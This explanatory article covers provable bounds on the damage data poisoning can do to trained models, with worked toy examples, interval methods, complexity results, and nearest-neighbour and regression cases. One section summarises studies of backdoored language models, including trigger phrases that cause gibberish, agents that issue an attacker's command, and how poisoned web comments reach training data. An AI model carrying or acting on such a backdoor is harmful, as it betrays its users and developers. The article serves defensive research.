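# Certifying the effect of data poisoning: the exact worst case and provable upper bounds

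## Data poisoning and the worst-case question

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change the model trained on it. The attacker edits, adds or deletes some of the training examples but does not modify the finished model directly. Developers gather data from public web pages, users and contractors, usually far more than they can check, so they have reason to ask how much damage such an attacker could do at most. A proof can establish either the exact maximum over every alteration available to the attacker or an upper bound, which the maximum cannot exceed but may be well below. Both results depend on how the model is trained, which alterations count as possible and what counts as damage.

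### How a model learns from a training set

A training set D is a list of N examples. Each example pairs some features x (the pixels of an image, the measurements of a flower) with a label y, the answer the model should give. The model f(x, θ) turns features into a prediction, and its parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Gradient descent starts from some initial θ and repeatedly shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples at each step:

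θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (average gradient of L over the batch)

The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the learning rate α sets the length of the step.

A toy example, small enough to work by hand, has four training points on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The left two have the label −1 and the right two the label +1. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts the sign of θx. Its loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθx), which falls to zero once the model is right by a margin of 1. Each point with a nonzero loss contributes yx to the gradient step. At θ = 0 all four points contribute, by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so one step over the whole set with step size α = 0.8 gives θ = 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2. The model then classifies every point correctly. We measure damage by counting the model's errors on four clean test points at the same positions, and without poisoning it makes none.

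### What the attacker wants

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a common division of attacks by goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, perhaps to the point of being unusable. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs, such as one loan application, and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack gives the model a hidden response to a trigger. For example, a system might read lane markings correctly until a traffic cone comes into view.

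Each goal corresponds to an attack objective J, a function of the trained parameters that the attacker tries to maximise. For general degradation, J can be the number of test errors, as in the toy model. For a targeted attack, it can be the number of chosen inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to stop training from converging can maximise the training loss summed over the whole run. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also controls the trigger at test time, so the search for the worst case has to cover altered test inputs as well as altered training data.

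### Evidence that poisoning is practical

The best-known recent result is from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to teach the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. In earlier work, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage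 of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, though. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested survival in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models further on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor survived. With the trigger present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. But 0.1% is several hundred times the share that was enough for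 gibberish. When the team cut the share to 0.0005%, using a kind of trigger that had worked far less well from the start, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish but too few to create a dangerous backdoor.

An attacker must also get the text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled web-crawl pages. In simulation, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the quality filters of a modern data pipeline let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these rates leaves about 0.13% of crawled documents open to an outsider, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of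 the same kind of corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents, which is feasible with automation.

General degradation seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with matched clean ones and measured how much worse they were at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share of the data. Under that rule, a fixed number of poisoned documents harms overall quality less as the training set grows, but the same number may still plant a backdoor.

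### Threat models

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make to the training data. It sets a budget n, the largest number of training examples the attacker may alter, add or remove, and rules for what may be done to each. Work on certificates usually also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the data, the model and the training settings. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee that holds against one who does doesn't depend on keeping those details secret.

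**Bounded changes.** The attacker picks up to n examples and moves the features of each by at most ε and the label by at most ν:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ν

The double bars measure the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single feature. Examples of small changes are slightly retouched photographs and slightly inaccurate sensor readings. In the toy model with n = 2, ε = 0.5 and fixed labels, the attacker can weaken two of the pulls by 0.5 each. This lowers their sum from 6 to 5 and θ from 1.2 to 1.0, but the test errors stay at zero.

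In a **label-flip** attack, ε = 0, so the features stay the same, and the attacker may replace up to n labels with wrong ones. A careless or bribed annotator could do this. Flipping the label at 2 changes its pull from +2 to −2. The sum drops to 2 and θ to 0.4, which still classifies everything correctly. Flipping the label at −2 as well makes the sum −2 and θ = −0.4, and the model gets all four test points wrong.

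In a **removal** attack, the attacker deletes a set S of at most n examples, so that D′ = D \ S. Deleting both outer points from the toy set leaves two pulls of 1, and θ is 0.8 with no errors. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same set of alterations also describes removal without an attacker, as when people ask a company to delete their data.

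**Substitution.** The attacker takes out up to n examples and puts the same number of arbitrary points in their place:

D′ = (D \ S) ∪ S′, where S and S′ have the same size, at most n

This is by far the strongest of the four. Suppose features may lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Replacing the example at 2 with a point at 10 labelled −1 contributes a pull of −10, so the sum falls to −6 and θ becomes −1.2. One planted point has inverted the model, which took two label flips. Much of this strength comes from the permitted range. If features had to lie between −2 and 2, a single substitution could do no more than a single flip. Some papers use a variant in which the attacker may add or remove up to n points, so the training set can grow or shrink.

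One threat model can contain another. Every label flip is also a bounded change if the bounds allow labels to change, and every bounded change is also a substitution if the altered point stays within the permitted range. A guarantee against the larger set of attacks therefore also holds for the smaller set, though it usually gives a more pessimistic figure.

### The question as a formula

With these parts in place, the worst case is

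J* = max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

D is the original training set, and T(D) is the collection of all training sets that the threat model permits, including D itself. D′ is any member of that collection. M is the training procedure, which takes a training set and returns trained parameters. It includes the architecture, the learning rate, the number of steps, the random seed and the order of the data; most of this work holds the last two fixed. M(D′) is the model the developer would get after the attack. J measures the damage in that model, and J* is the highest value of J that any permitted training set can produce.

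A certificate is a proof that J* is no larger than a stated number. For the toy model under label flips, J* is 0 when n = 1 and 4 when n = 2, so one more flip can take the model directly from entirely right to entirely wrong.

### How this differs from altered test inputs

Most research on provable robustness concerns a different attacker, who perturbs the input to a trained model and does not interfere with training. The problem is to determine whether any x′ within distance ε of a given input x changes the model's prediction f(x′, θ). The parameters θ are known and fixed, so the only unknown is the input x′.

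Under poisoning, the unknown is the whole training set, and every parameter may change with it. A second training step in the toy model shows how the effects spread. On clean data, θ = 1.2 already classifies each example with a margin above 1, so the losses are zero and the second step changes nothing. If the label at 2 is flipped, the first step ends at θ = 0.4, where every margin is below 1. The three unaltered examples and the corrupted one then all contribute gradients in the second step, which moves θ to 0.8. The unaltered examples have different gradients than in the clean run because training evaluates them at a different θ. In a real run, this happens at each of thousands of steps, for every parameter.

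The algebra is also harder. One layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs z by weights W and adds a constant. If W is known, the result is linear in the unknown z. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) must treat W as a variable too, so each layer and the gradient calculations that follow it contain products of two unknowns. Certification tools for finished models therefore do not apply directly.

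### Why testing known attacks cannot establish safety

A developer could poison the training set with every published attack, retrain, and measure the damage. Each trial evaluates J(M(D′)) for one D′. The result can never exceed J*, so it gives a lower bound on the worst case but not an upper bound. In the toy model, a tester with a budget of two might flip the labels at −1 and 1, the points nearest the boundary, because mistakes look most natural there. The pulls then sum to 2 and the test errors stay at zero, whereas flipping the labels at −2 and 2 would destroy the model.

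Hu and colleagues found something close to this when they tried an older style of poisoned document and a new one on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Both attacks used the same trigger and poisoned the same share of the data, 0.1%. The older style succeeded on 3.2% of prompts and the new one on 92.7%. A developer who had run the older attack a year earlier would have had seemingly solid evidence that the model resists this kind of poisoning. Similarly, Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 documents did not suffice applies only to the kind of documents they wrote.

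Ordinary quality tests help even less against backdoors, since the attacker wants the model to pass them. After the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Defences designed for particular attacks have the same weakness as tests designed for particular attacks. Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which even the latest defence gives a developer no guarantee against the next attack.

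The developer also cannot try every permitted training set. With 100 examples, there are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five binary labels, and each requires a separate training run. If the attacker may shift features by any amount up to ε, there are infinitely many permitted training sets. An upper bound on J* therefore has to come from an argument that covers all of T(D) at once.

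## What an exact maximum proves and what an upper bound proves

For a given training procedure, threat model and attack objective, the worst case J* is a single number. Developers rarely know it, but they can often trap it between two numbers that they do know:

damage from any known attack ≤ J* ≤ any upper bound

Testing known attacks supplies the left-hand number, and a proof supplies the right-hand one.

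Suppose a developer will accept up to 5 errors on 100 test examples. The strongest known attack causes 3 errors and the best available upper bound is 20, so J* could be anywhere from 3 to 20, and the developer can't yet tell whether the model is safe. An attack that causes 6 errors would show that the model is unsafe by the developer's standard, and an upper bound of 5 would show that it is safe. More attacks that cause 5 or fewer errors, or more bounds above 5, would not settle the question. If the best attack and the best bound meet, say at 4 errors, then J* is exactly 4. Solvers for mixed-integer programs find J* by improving an attack and a bound together until the two are equal.

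An exact analysis shows whether the model is safe, which it is if J* is 4 but not if J* is 9. If J* is 9, the analysis also supplies a permitted training set that causes the 9 errors, and the developer can confirm this by retraining once on that set and counting the errors. Confirming that no other set causes more errors is much harder, since that depends on the solver's entire search. The set also shows which examples a perfect attacker would alter, so the developer knows what to inspect first. An upper bound of 9 provides none of this, because there may be no permitted training set that causes 9 errors.

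### Sound, complete, tight and vacuous

A certification method is sound if it never certifies something false. It is complete if it certifies every true case, given enough time. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "not certified" is sound, and one that always returns "certified" is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the related problem of altered test inputs, describes a sound method as one that misses no violation but may raise false alarms, and a complete method as one that raises no false alarms.

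Methods that compute upper bounds are sound but usually incomplete. In the example above, J* might be 4 while the bound is 20, and the developer would get no certificate even though the model qualifies for one. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, acknowledge that their method may fail to give a guarantee for a robust model, and accept this because they consider the exact problem infeasible. Exact analysis is both sound and complete, so a failure to certify is informative too. *SoK* (2020), another survey of test-time robustness, defines a method as complete if every answer of "not verified" guarantees that a successful attack exists.

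Authors disagree on what to call the two kinds of method. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, reserves "verification" for methods that are sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. *SoK* calls both "verification", and Sosnin's group later used "Exact Certification" in the title of a paper about a complete method. Readers therefore can't rely on these terms and have to check which guarantee a paper offers.

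Tightness is how close an upper bound lies to J*. A vacuous bound adds nothing to what was already known. For example, a bound of 100 errors on 100 test examples is vacuous because a model cannot make more than 100 errors, and it corresponds to a certified accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting of their exact-certification experiments, which they attribute to the small training sets.

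A vacuous bound can still be tight. In the four-point classifier described earlier, an attacker with two label flips can make the model wrong on all four test points, so an upper bound of 4 errors is vacuous but exactly right. With one flip, J* is 0, and the same bound is as loose as possible. A certified accuracy of 0% is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is fragile or the method is weak, but the exact maximum would be.

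### A safe model that intervals fail to certify

This one-parameter example shows how a sound method can fail to certify a safe model. The model predicts f(x) = θx and is trained on three identical examples with x = 1 and label y = 1. The loss is ½(θx − y)², θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and every step uses all three examples. The attacker may change one label to any value between −1 and 1. The developer needs the prediction at x = 1, which equals θ, to be positive after three steps.

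Each example contributes a gradient of θ − y, so the average gradient is θ − m, where m is the average of the three labels. One step of training is

θ(new) = θ − 0.5 × (θ − m)

On clean data m is 1. If the attacker changes one label to −1, m falls to 1/3, so the attack can produce any m between 1/3 and 1. The update simplifies to 0.5θ + 0.5m, so each step moves θ halfway towards m. Starting from 0, θ becomes m/2, then 3m/4, then 7m/8. After three steps its exact range is 7/24 to 7/8, or 0.292 to 0.875. The prediction stays positive under every permitted attack, and the worst attack sets the label to −1.

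Interval bound propagation is a simple, general way to compute upper bounds. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the operations of training, in the order in which the program performs them. For this model, that means finding limits for the gradient and then subtracting half of it from θ. To be sound, subtraction has to allow for every pairing of values from the two intervals:

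[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

In the first step, θ is exactly 0, so the gradient lies in [−1, −1/3] and the new θ lies in [1/6, 1/2], which matches the exact range. In the second step, the lowest gradient is 1/6 − 1 = −5/6 and the highest is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Subtracting half the gradient from θ gives a lower limit of 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 and an upper limit of 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12. In the third step, the gradient lies in [−11/12, 7/12], which puts θ in [−5/24, 33/24].

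| After step | Exact range of θ | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 to 0.500 | 0.167 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 to 0.750 | 0.083 to 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.292 to 0.875 | −0.208 to 1.375 |

The interval contains the exact range at every step, as soundness requires. But the final interval includes negative values, so the method cannot certify the model, even though the model is safe.

The same figures fit the ordering at the start of the section. Let J be the amount by which the prediction falls short of 1, so the model is safe if J stays below 1. An attacker who guesses that 0 is a damaging label causes a shortfall of 0.417. The true worst case J* is 0.708, so the model is safe, but the upper bound from intervals is 1.208, which is too high to prove it.

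### How the connection between repeated variables gets lost

The extra width arises because θ appears twice in the update, as the starting value and inside the gradient. Interval arithmetic treats these appearances as independent, although they always have the same value. The upper limit of 11/12 in the second step combines a starting value of θ = 1/2 with a gradient of −5/6, but the gradient is −5/6 only when θ is 1/6. In the simplified form, 0.5θ + 0.5m, θ appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range at every step.

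Lorenz and colleagues state the general rule in their analysis of FullCert that when one interval is subtracted from another, their half-widths add. Each training step therefore increases the half-width of θ by the learning rate times the half-width of the gradient, so the interval can never shrink. In actual training on this model, if two runs use the same labels but start from different values of θ, each step halves the distance between them, because the larger θ has the larger gradient and moves down further. The exact range therefore never becomes wider than 2/3, however long training continues, while the interval is 1.58 wide after three steps and would be 37.8 wide after ten.

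Simplifying the formula by hand works here because the model is small. In a neural network, each input and each weight feeds into many later quantities, and algebra usually cannot rewrite the formula so that each appears only once. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs, each between 0 and 2. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂, with any negative result replaced by zero. The output is the second unit minus the first. Taken separately, the first unit ranges from 0 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2, so intervals give an output between −4 and 2. But x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are non-negative, so the true maximum is 0. The MIBP-Cert method tracks these connections within each training step but drops them between steps, because keeping them for the whole run would require too much computation.

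Separate limits on each parameter, even exact ones, also ignore how the parameters are related. Suppose poisoning can leave a two-parameter model only at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the prediction is θ₁ + θ₂ − 0.5, which equals 0.5 in both cases. The exact limits on each parameter are 0 and 1, but the box they define also contains (0, 0), where the prediction is −0.5. A method that checks the whole box therefore cannot certify that the prediction stays positive.

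Sosnin and colleagues observed this in *Abstract Gradient Training* on a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. They computed exact limits for each parameter by optimisation, then retrained the model with every possible flip and found that each limit was reached by at least one flip. Even so, the region where they could certify predictions was slightly smaller than the region where no flip changed them. Each of the twenty exact limits applies to a single parameter, but the predictions depend on all ten parameters together.

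Certified accuracy has a similar weakness when the method examines test examples one at a time. Suppose one alteration makes the model wrong on example A, and a different alteration makes it wrong on example B, but no alteration does both. Neither example counts as certified, even though an attacker can cause only one of the two errors. *Abstract Gradient Training* notes that a certificate for a whole batch of examples can be tighter than separate ones, but takes more computation. Even an exact method, if applied to each example separately, gives only an upper bound on the total number of errors.

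### Whether a loose bound is of any use

A loose bound can still certify a model that is far enough from becoming unsafe. Suppose the attacker in the three-step example can move the label only between 0.5 and 1. The exact range of θ after three steps is then 0.729 to 0.875, and the intervals give 0.604 to 1. The interval range is still 2.7 times as wide as the exact one, but every value in it is positive, so it certifies the model. Intervals certify this model as long as the label must stay above about −0.62, although the model is safe for any label above −2. If the developer's labelling software rejects anything below −0.5, the intervals already prove the model safe, and an exact analysis would not change that verdict.

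In experiments too, extra precision made a real difference only at the largest perturbation tested. Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with two looser methods, one of them FullCert, on a simple two-dimensional dataset whose classes form interlocking half circles. The attacker could shift every feature of every training point by a small amount. At shifts of 0.0001 and 0.001, all three methods certified between 82% and 84% of test points. At 0.01, the looser methods fell to 69.0% and 71.5%, while MIBP-Cert still certified 81.4%. However, a wide margin does not always help. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes that, for altered test inputs, incomplete methods can give bounds on larger models that are too loose to use.

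Developers can also use loose bounds to compare designs, though this is riskier. Sosnin and colleagues trained networks to predict household electricity consumption and bounded their error under a fixed attack. The guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks, deteriorated faster at higher learning rates, and were stronger with larger batches. The batch size effect probably reflects a real difference in vulnerability, since a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of a larger batch. The effect of width and depth is harder to interpret. Larger networks may be easier to poison, but they also involve more operations in which intervals lose the connection between variables, and the bounds alone cannot separate these explanations.

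The three-step model shows how ranking designs by their bounds can go wrong. If the developer stops after one step, intervals certify the model, because θ is at least 0.167, but after three steps they do not. The true minimum after three steps is 0.292, so longer training gives the attacked model a larger margin of safety. Someone who chose between the two designs by their interval bounds would pick the worse one. Lorenz and colleagues conclude from analysing FullCert that fewer training steps give more precise results. They attribute this partly to the smaller number of approximations and partly to the attacker's smaller influence on a short run. Only the second is a reason to think that the model itself is safer.

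*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a related problem in research on altered test inputs, where models trained with one robustness method can perform poorly when researchers assess them with a mismatched verifier. A model's ranking may therefore depend on which verifier the researchers chose.

One way to check a ranking is to run strong attacks on both designs. If the attacks do more damage to the design with the worse bound, the ranking becomes more plausible. It becomes certain only if a known attack on one design does more damage than the other design's upper bound. For example, if an attack on design A causes 12 errors and the upper bound for design B is 10, B has the better worst case, even if both bounds are loose.

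## When the exact maximum is hard to compute and when it is easy

The most direct way to find the worst case J* is to train a model on every permitted training set and record the largest damage. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, use this procedure as a baseline and note that it is sound and complete given unlimited time. It works for any learner, but the computation it needs grows with the number of permitted training sets.

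Take the earlier case of 100 binary labels, with a budget of 5 flips. The developer has to train on the clean set, on the 100 sets with one flip, on the 4,950 sets with two flips, and so on:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496

At one second per run, a single machine would need two and a half years and a thousand machines would need 22 hours, which might be acceptable for a small model in an important role. With a budget of 10, the number of possible training sets rises to 19.4 trillion, and a thousand machines would need about 600 years. Extra classes also raise the count. With ten classes, each altered label can take nine wrong values, so a budget of 5 allows about 4.5 trillion training sets.

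An attacker who removes examples has the same number of options as one who flips binary labels, because each chooses only which examples to change. Li and colleagues work with budgets as large as 180 on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The number of ways to remove up to 180 of these images is 531 digits long.

Enumeration is impossible when features can change continuously. A developer could try a grid of shifts, but the most damaging shift may lie between two grid points, so the grid gives only a lower bound on J*.

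### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how the work grows with their size. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

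To turn the poisoning question into a yes/no problem, the developer picks a level of damage k and asks whether some permitted training set causes at least that much. If the training run has a fixed random seed and data order, the developer can verify a "yes" by retraining once on the poisoned training set. Deciding whether such a training set exists is therefore in NP, and deciding that none exists is in coNP. This holds if the computer stores each number in a limited number of bits and the number of training steps counts towards the size of the problem.

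Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, apply similar reasoning to altered test inputs. They prove that finding an altered input that changes a classifier's prediction is in NP if the classifier runs in polynomial time, and is also NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero).

Lorenz and colleagues write in *MIBP-Cert* that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, citing Marro and Lombardi. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some condition holds?" Under a standard conjecture, its hardest problems would remain intractable even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

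Marro and Lombardi prove a Σ₂ᵖ result for a different problem. They ask whether a network has parameters θ that give the same prediction for every input x′ within ε of a given x. The developer chooses θ freely, and the attacker then alters the test input, not the training data. The theorem is about how hard it is to make a model robust, and it does not show that poisoning a fixed training run is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

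Poisoning a fixed run cannot be that hard unless the conjecture is false, because we can check a proposed attack by retraining, which puts the attack problem in NP. Computing the exact value of J* is not much harder, since a binary search over k finds it with a modest number of yes/no questions. Lorenz and colleagues may still be right that exact bounds are infeasible for networks of useful size, since NP-hard problems are often infeasible too. Their method does not depend on which class the problem belongs to.

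Poisoning can take the harder form if "training" means finding the parameters with the lowest possible loss, instead of running a fixed number of steps. To check an attack, the developer must then confirm that no other parameters have a lower loss on the poisoned data. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a gradient of zero confirms this and the problem stays in NP. A neural network's loss can have many local minima, and no quick check is known in general.

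The harder form also appears when a developer looks for a learning rate or random seed that is safe against every permitted attack, because the developer chooses first and the attacker can then respond with any of those attacks. Backdoors do not add this difficulty, because the developer can check the poisoned data and the trigger together by retraining once and testing once.

Membership in NP sets only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and many easy problems are in NP. Sosnin and colleagues write the whole poisoning problem as a mixed-integer program and note that such programs are NP-hard in general. For some learners, however, the program has enough structure that sorting a list solves it.

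### Nearest neighbours with a fixed K

A K-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training set. To classify a test input, it finds the K closest training examples and predicts the most common label among them. If the developer fixes K in advance, the attacker can change a prediction only by changing which label is most common among those K examples.

With K = 5 and two classes, A and B, suppose the five nearest neighbours of a test input are labelled A, B, A, A, A, from nearest to farthest. A wins the vote 4 to 1. The attacker's best insertion is a B example as close as possible to the test input, which pushes the farthest neighbour out of the vote. One insertion makes the vote 3 to 2, and a second makes it 2 to 3 and changes the prediction.

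Suppose the order is A, A, A, A, B. The first insertion pushes out the only B neighbour, so the vote stays at 4 to 1, and the attacker needs three insertions to win. In either case, the developer can find the exact worst case by recounting the vote after each insertion. This requires no training, and the size of the training set hardly matters.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, give a formula that covers inserted, removed and modified examples together. If the winning label has s₁ votes and the runner-up has s₂, the prediction survives any alteration of up to

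⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

training examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula allows one more example in some cases if the tie-breaking rule favours the winning label. The division by two reflects the fact that one alteration can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

For a vote of 4 to 1, the formula guarantees that the prediction survives one alteration. This limit is exact if the attacker can substitute arbitrary examples, because replacing two A neighbours with B examples changes the outcome. If the attacker can only insert examples, the limit is still exact for the order A, B, A, A, A, but it is too low for A, A, A, A, B, where the prediction survives two insertions. The same formula can give the exact worst case for one threat model and only a bound for another.

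When examples can be removed, the developer has to look beyond the first five neighbours, because the next nearest example replaces each deleted neighbour in the vote. With a budget of 2, the developer examines the seven nearest examples. If the sixth and seventh are both B, the seven contain four As and three Bs, and deleting two As leaves B ahead by 3 to 2. If they are both A, deleting two As leaves A ahead by 4 to 1, so the prediction stays A.

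### When the data also determines K

Developers usually choose K by cross-validation. They split the training data into groups, predict each group from the others using many values of K, and keep the value that gives the fewest errors. A poisoned example far from the test input can then change the prediction by changing K. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a poisoned example outside the test input's three nearest neighbours. Its presence raises the chosen K from 3 to 5, and the two extra neighbours reverse the vote.

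The formula from Jia and colleagues assumes that K stays the same, so its guarantee does not hold for a system that learns K from the poisoned data. The same limitation applies to any certificate that leaves out an earlier part of training. The developer has to either choose the settings from that part without using untrusted data or include their selection in the analysis.

Li and colleagues assume that the training set may already contain up to n poisoned examples, and they ask whether removing any of those examples could change the prediction. They take this threat model from Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, who introduced it for decision trees.

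Their method first runs a quick check without cross-validation. For each candidate K, it takes the K + n nearest neighbours, deletes n examples with the winning label and recounts the votes. If the same label wins for every K, both before and after the deletions, no permitted removal can change the prediction. The check is sound because it covers every K that cross-validation might choose, but it is incomplete because n removals may not be able to make cross-validation choose some of those values.

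If the quick check fails, the method searches for a removal that changes the prediction. For each K, it uses binary search to find the smallest number of nearby examples that the removal must include, which takes 8 checks instead of 180 when n = 180. It then tries only the sets that include at least that many. Computing K from scratch on MNIST can take 30 minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every candidate set, so the method saves the cross-validation results from the original training set and updates only the errors that a removal can affect.

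The search can end with a proof, with a specific set of removals that changes the prediction, or with "unknown" if time runs out. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with n = 150, it settled every test case. An earlier method by the same group settled 36.0%, and the method of Jia and colleagues settled 10.0%. Those two methods can only certify, so they cannot settle cases in which an attack exists. Part of the improvement therefore comes from finding attacks and not from tighter bounds. Tighter bounds had already helped, though. *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that the group's earlier method covered the choice of K and was also more accurate on the voting step than the method of Jia and colleagues.

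### Changing many predictions at once

Counting votes gives the exact answer for one test input. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible has to find a single set of alterations that works on many inputs, and this can be hard even when K = 1 and the attacker inserts only one example.

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, turn this attack into a geometry problem. They draw a ball around each target input, with a radius equal to the distance from that input to its nearest training example. An inserted example that falls inside the ball becomes the new nearest neighbour and determines the prediction. The best position for the inserted example is therefore wherever the most balls overlap.

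With two features, the balls are discs. The region where the most discs overlap either has a corner where two circles cross or is an entire disc, so the developer need only check the crossings and the centres. A thousand inputs give at most about a million such points. With many features, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Vartanian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by translating a known hard problem into it, that of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. Their construction uses one feature for every point in the network, so it does not show that the two-feature problem is hard.

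Label flips raise a similar difficulty. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, divide the data at random into clusters, mostly keeping neighbours together. They find the best flips in each cluster by enumeration and then use dynamic programming, which builds up the solution one cluster at a time, to divide the budget between clusters. For N points, the attack causes on average at least J* − εN errors, where ε is now the accuracy that the user requests. The running time is

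N · 2^(2^(O(d + K/ε)))

where d is the number of features. The time grows only linearly with N, but the double exponent makes the guarantee impractical. Suppose K = 1, d = 2, ε = 0.1 and the constant hidden in the O is 1. The exponent is then 2¹² = 4,096, and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ has more than 1,200 digits. The result shows that the size of the training set alone does not make the problem hard, but it does not give developers a usable tool.

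Jia and colleagues give a joint guarantee that takes less computation but is not exact, for a slightly different learner. Radius nearest neighbours takes a vote from every training example within a fixed distance, so deleting one example does not bring another into the vote. Suppose two test inputs have different predicted labels. Each deleted example has only one label, so deleting it can remove a supporting vote from only one of the two predictions. The attacker then has to divide the deletions between them. Applying this to groups of test inputs raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 15.1% when the attacker could alter 1,000 examples.

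### Linear regression with altered labels

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. If X is a table with one row of features per training example and y is the list of labels, the fitted coefficients are

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a test input x is xᵀθ, which is a weighted sum of the training labels:

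prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z_N y_N, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The weights z depend on the features but not on the labels. If the attacker may change up to n labels by at most ν each, changing label i moves the prediction by at most ν|zᵢ|, and the changes simply add up. The largest possible change is therefore

ν × (the sum of the n largest values of |zᵢ|)

For example, suppose a model with one coefficient, no constant term and λ = 10 is trained on four points at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels equal to their positions. XᵀX is 30, so the weights for a test input at 2 are 2/40 times the positions, or 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The clean prediction is 1.5. If the attacker may change two labels by up to 1 each, the largest change in the prediction is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the exact range is 1.15 to 1.85. Without the penalty, the clean prediction would be 2, which is correct, but the attacker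 could move it by up to 0.47. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to the labels but also pulls its predictions towards zero.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, prove that a sorting method of this kind gives the exact range. They study labels that are unreliable for any reason, including honest mistakes and discrimination, but the calculation is the same when an attacker changes the labels. The method also allows a different range for each label, so the developer can give trustworthy labels a range of zero and sort the rest.

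For classification, the model can fit labels of −1 and +1 and predict the sign of its output. Flipping label i changes the output by −2zᵢyᵢ, so to turn a positive prediction negative, the attacker flips the n labels with the largest positive values of zᵢyᵢ.

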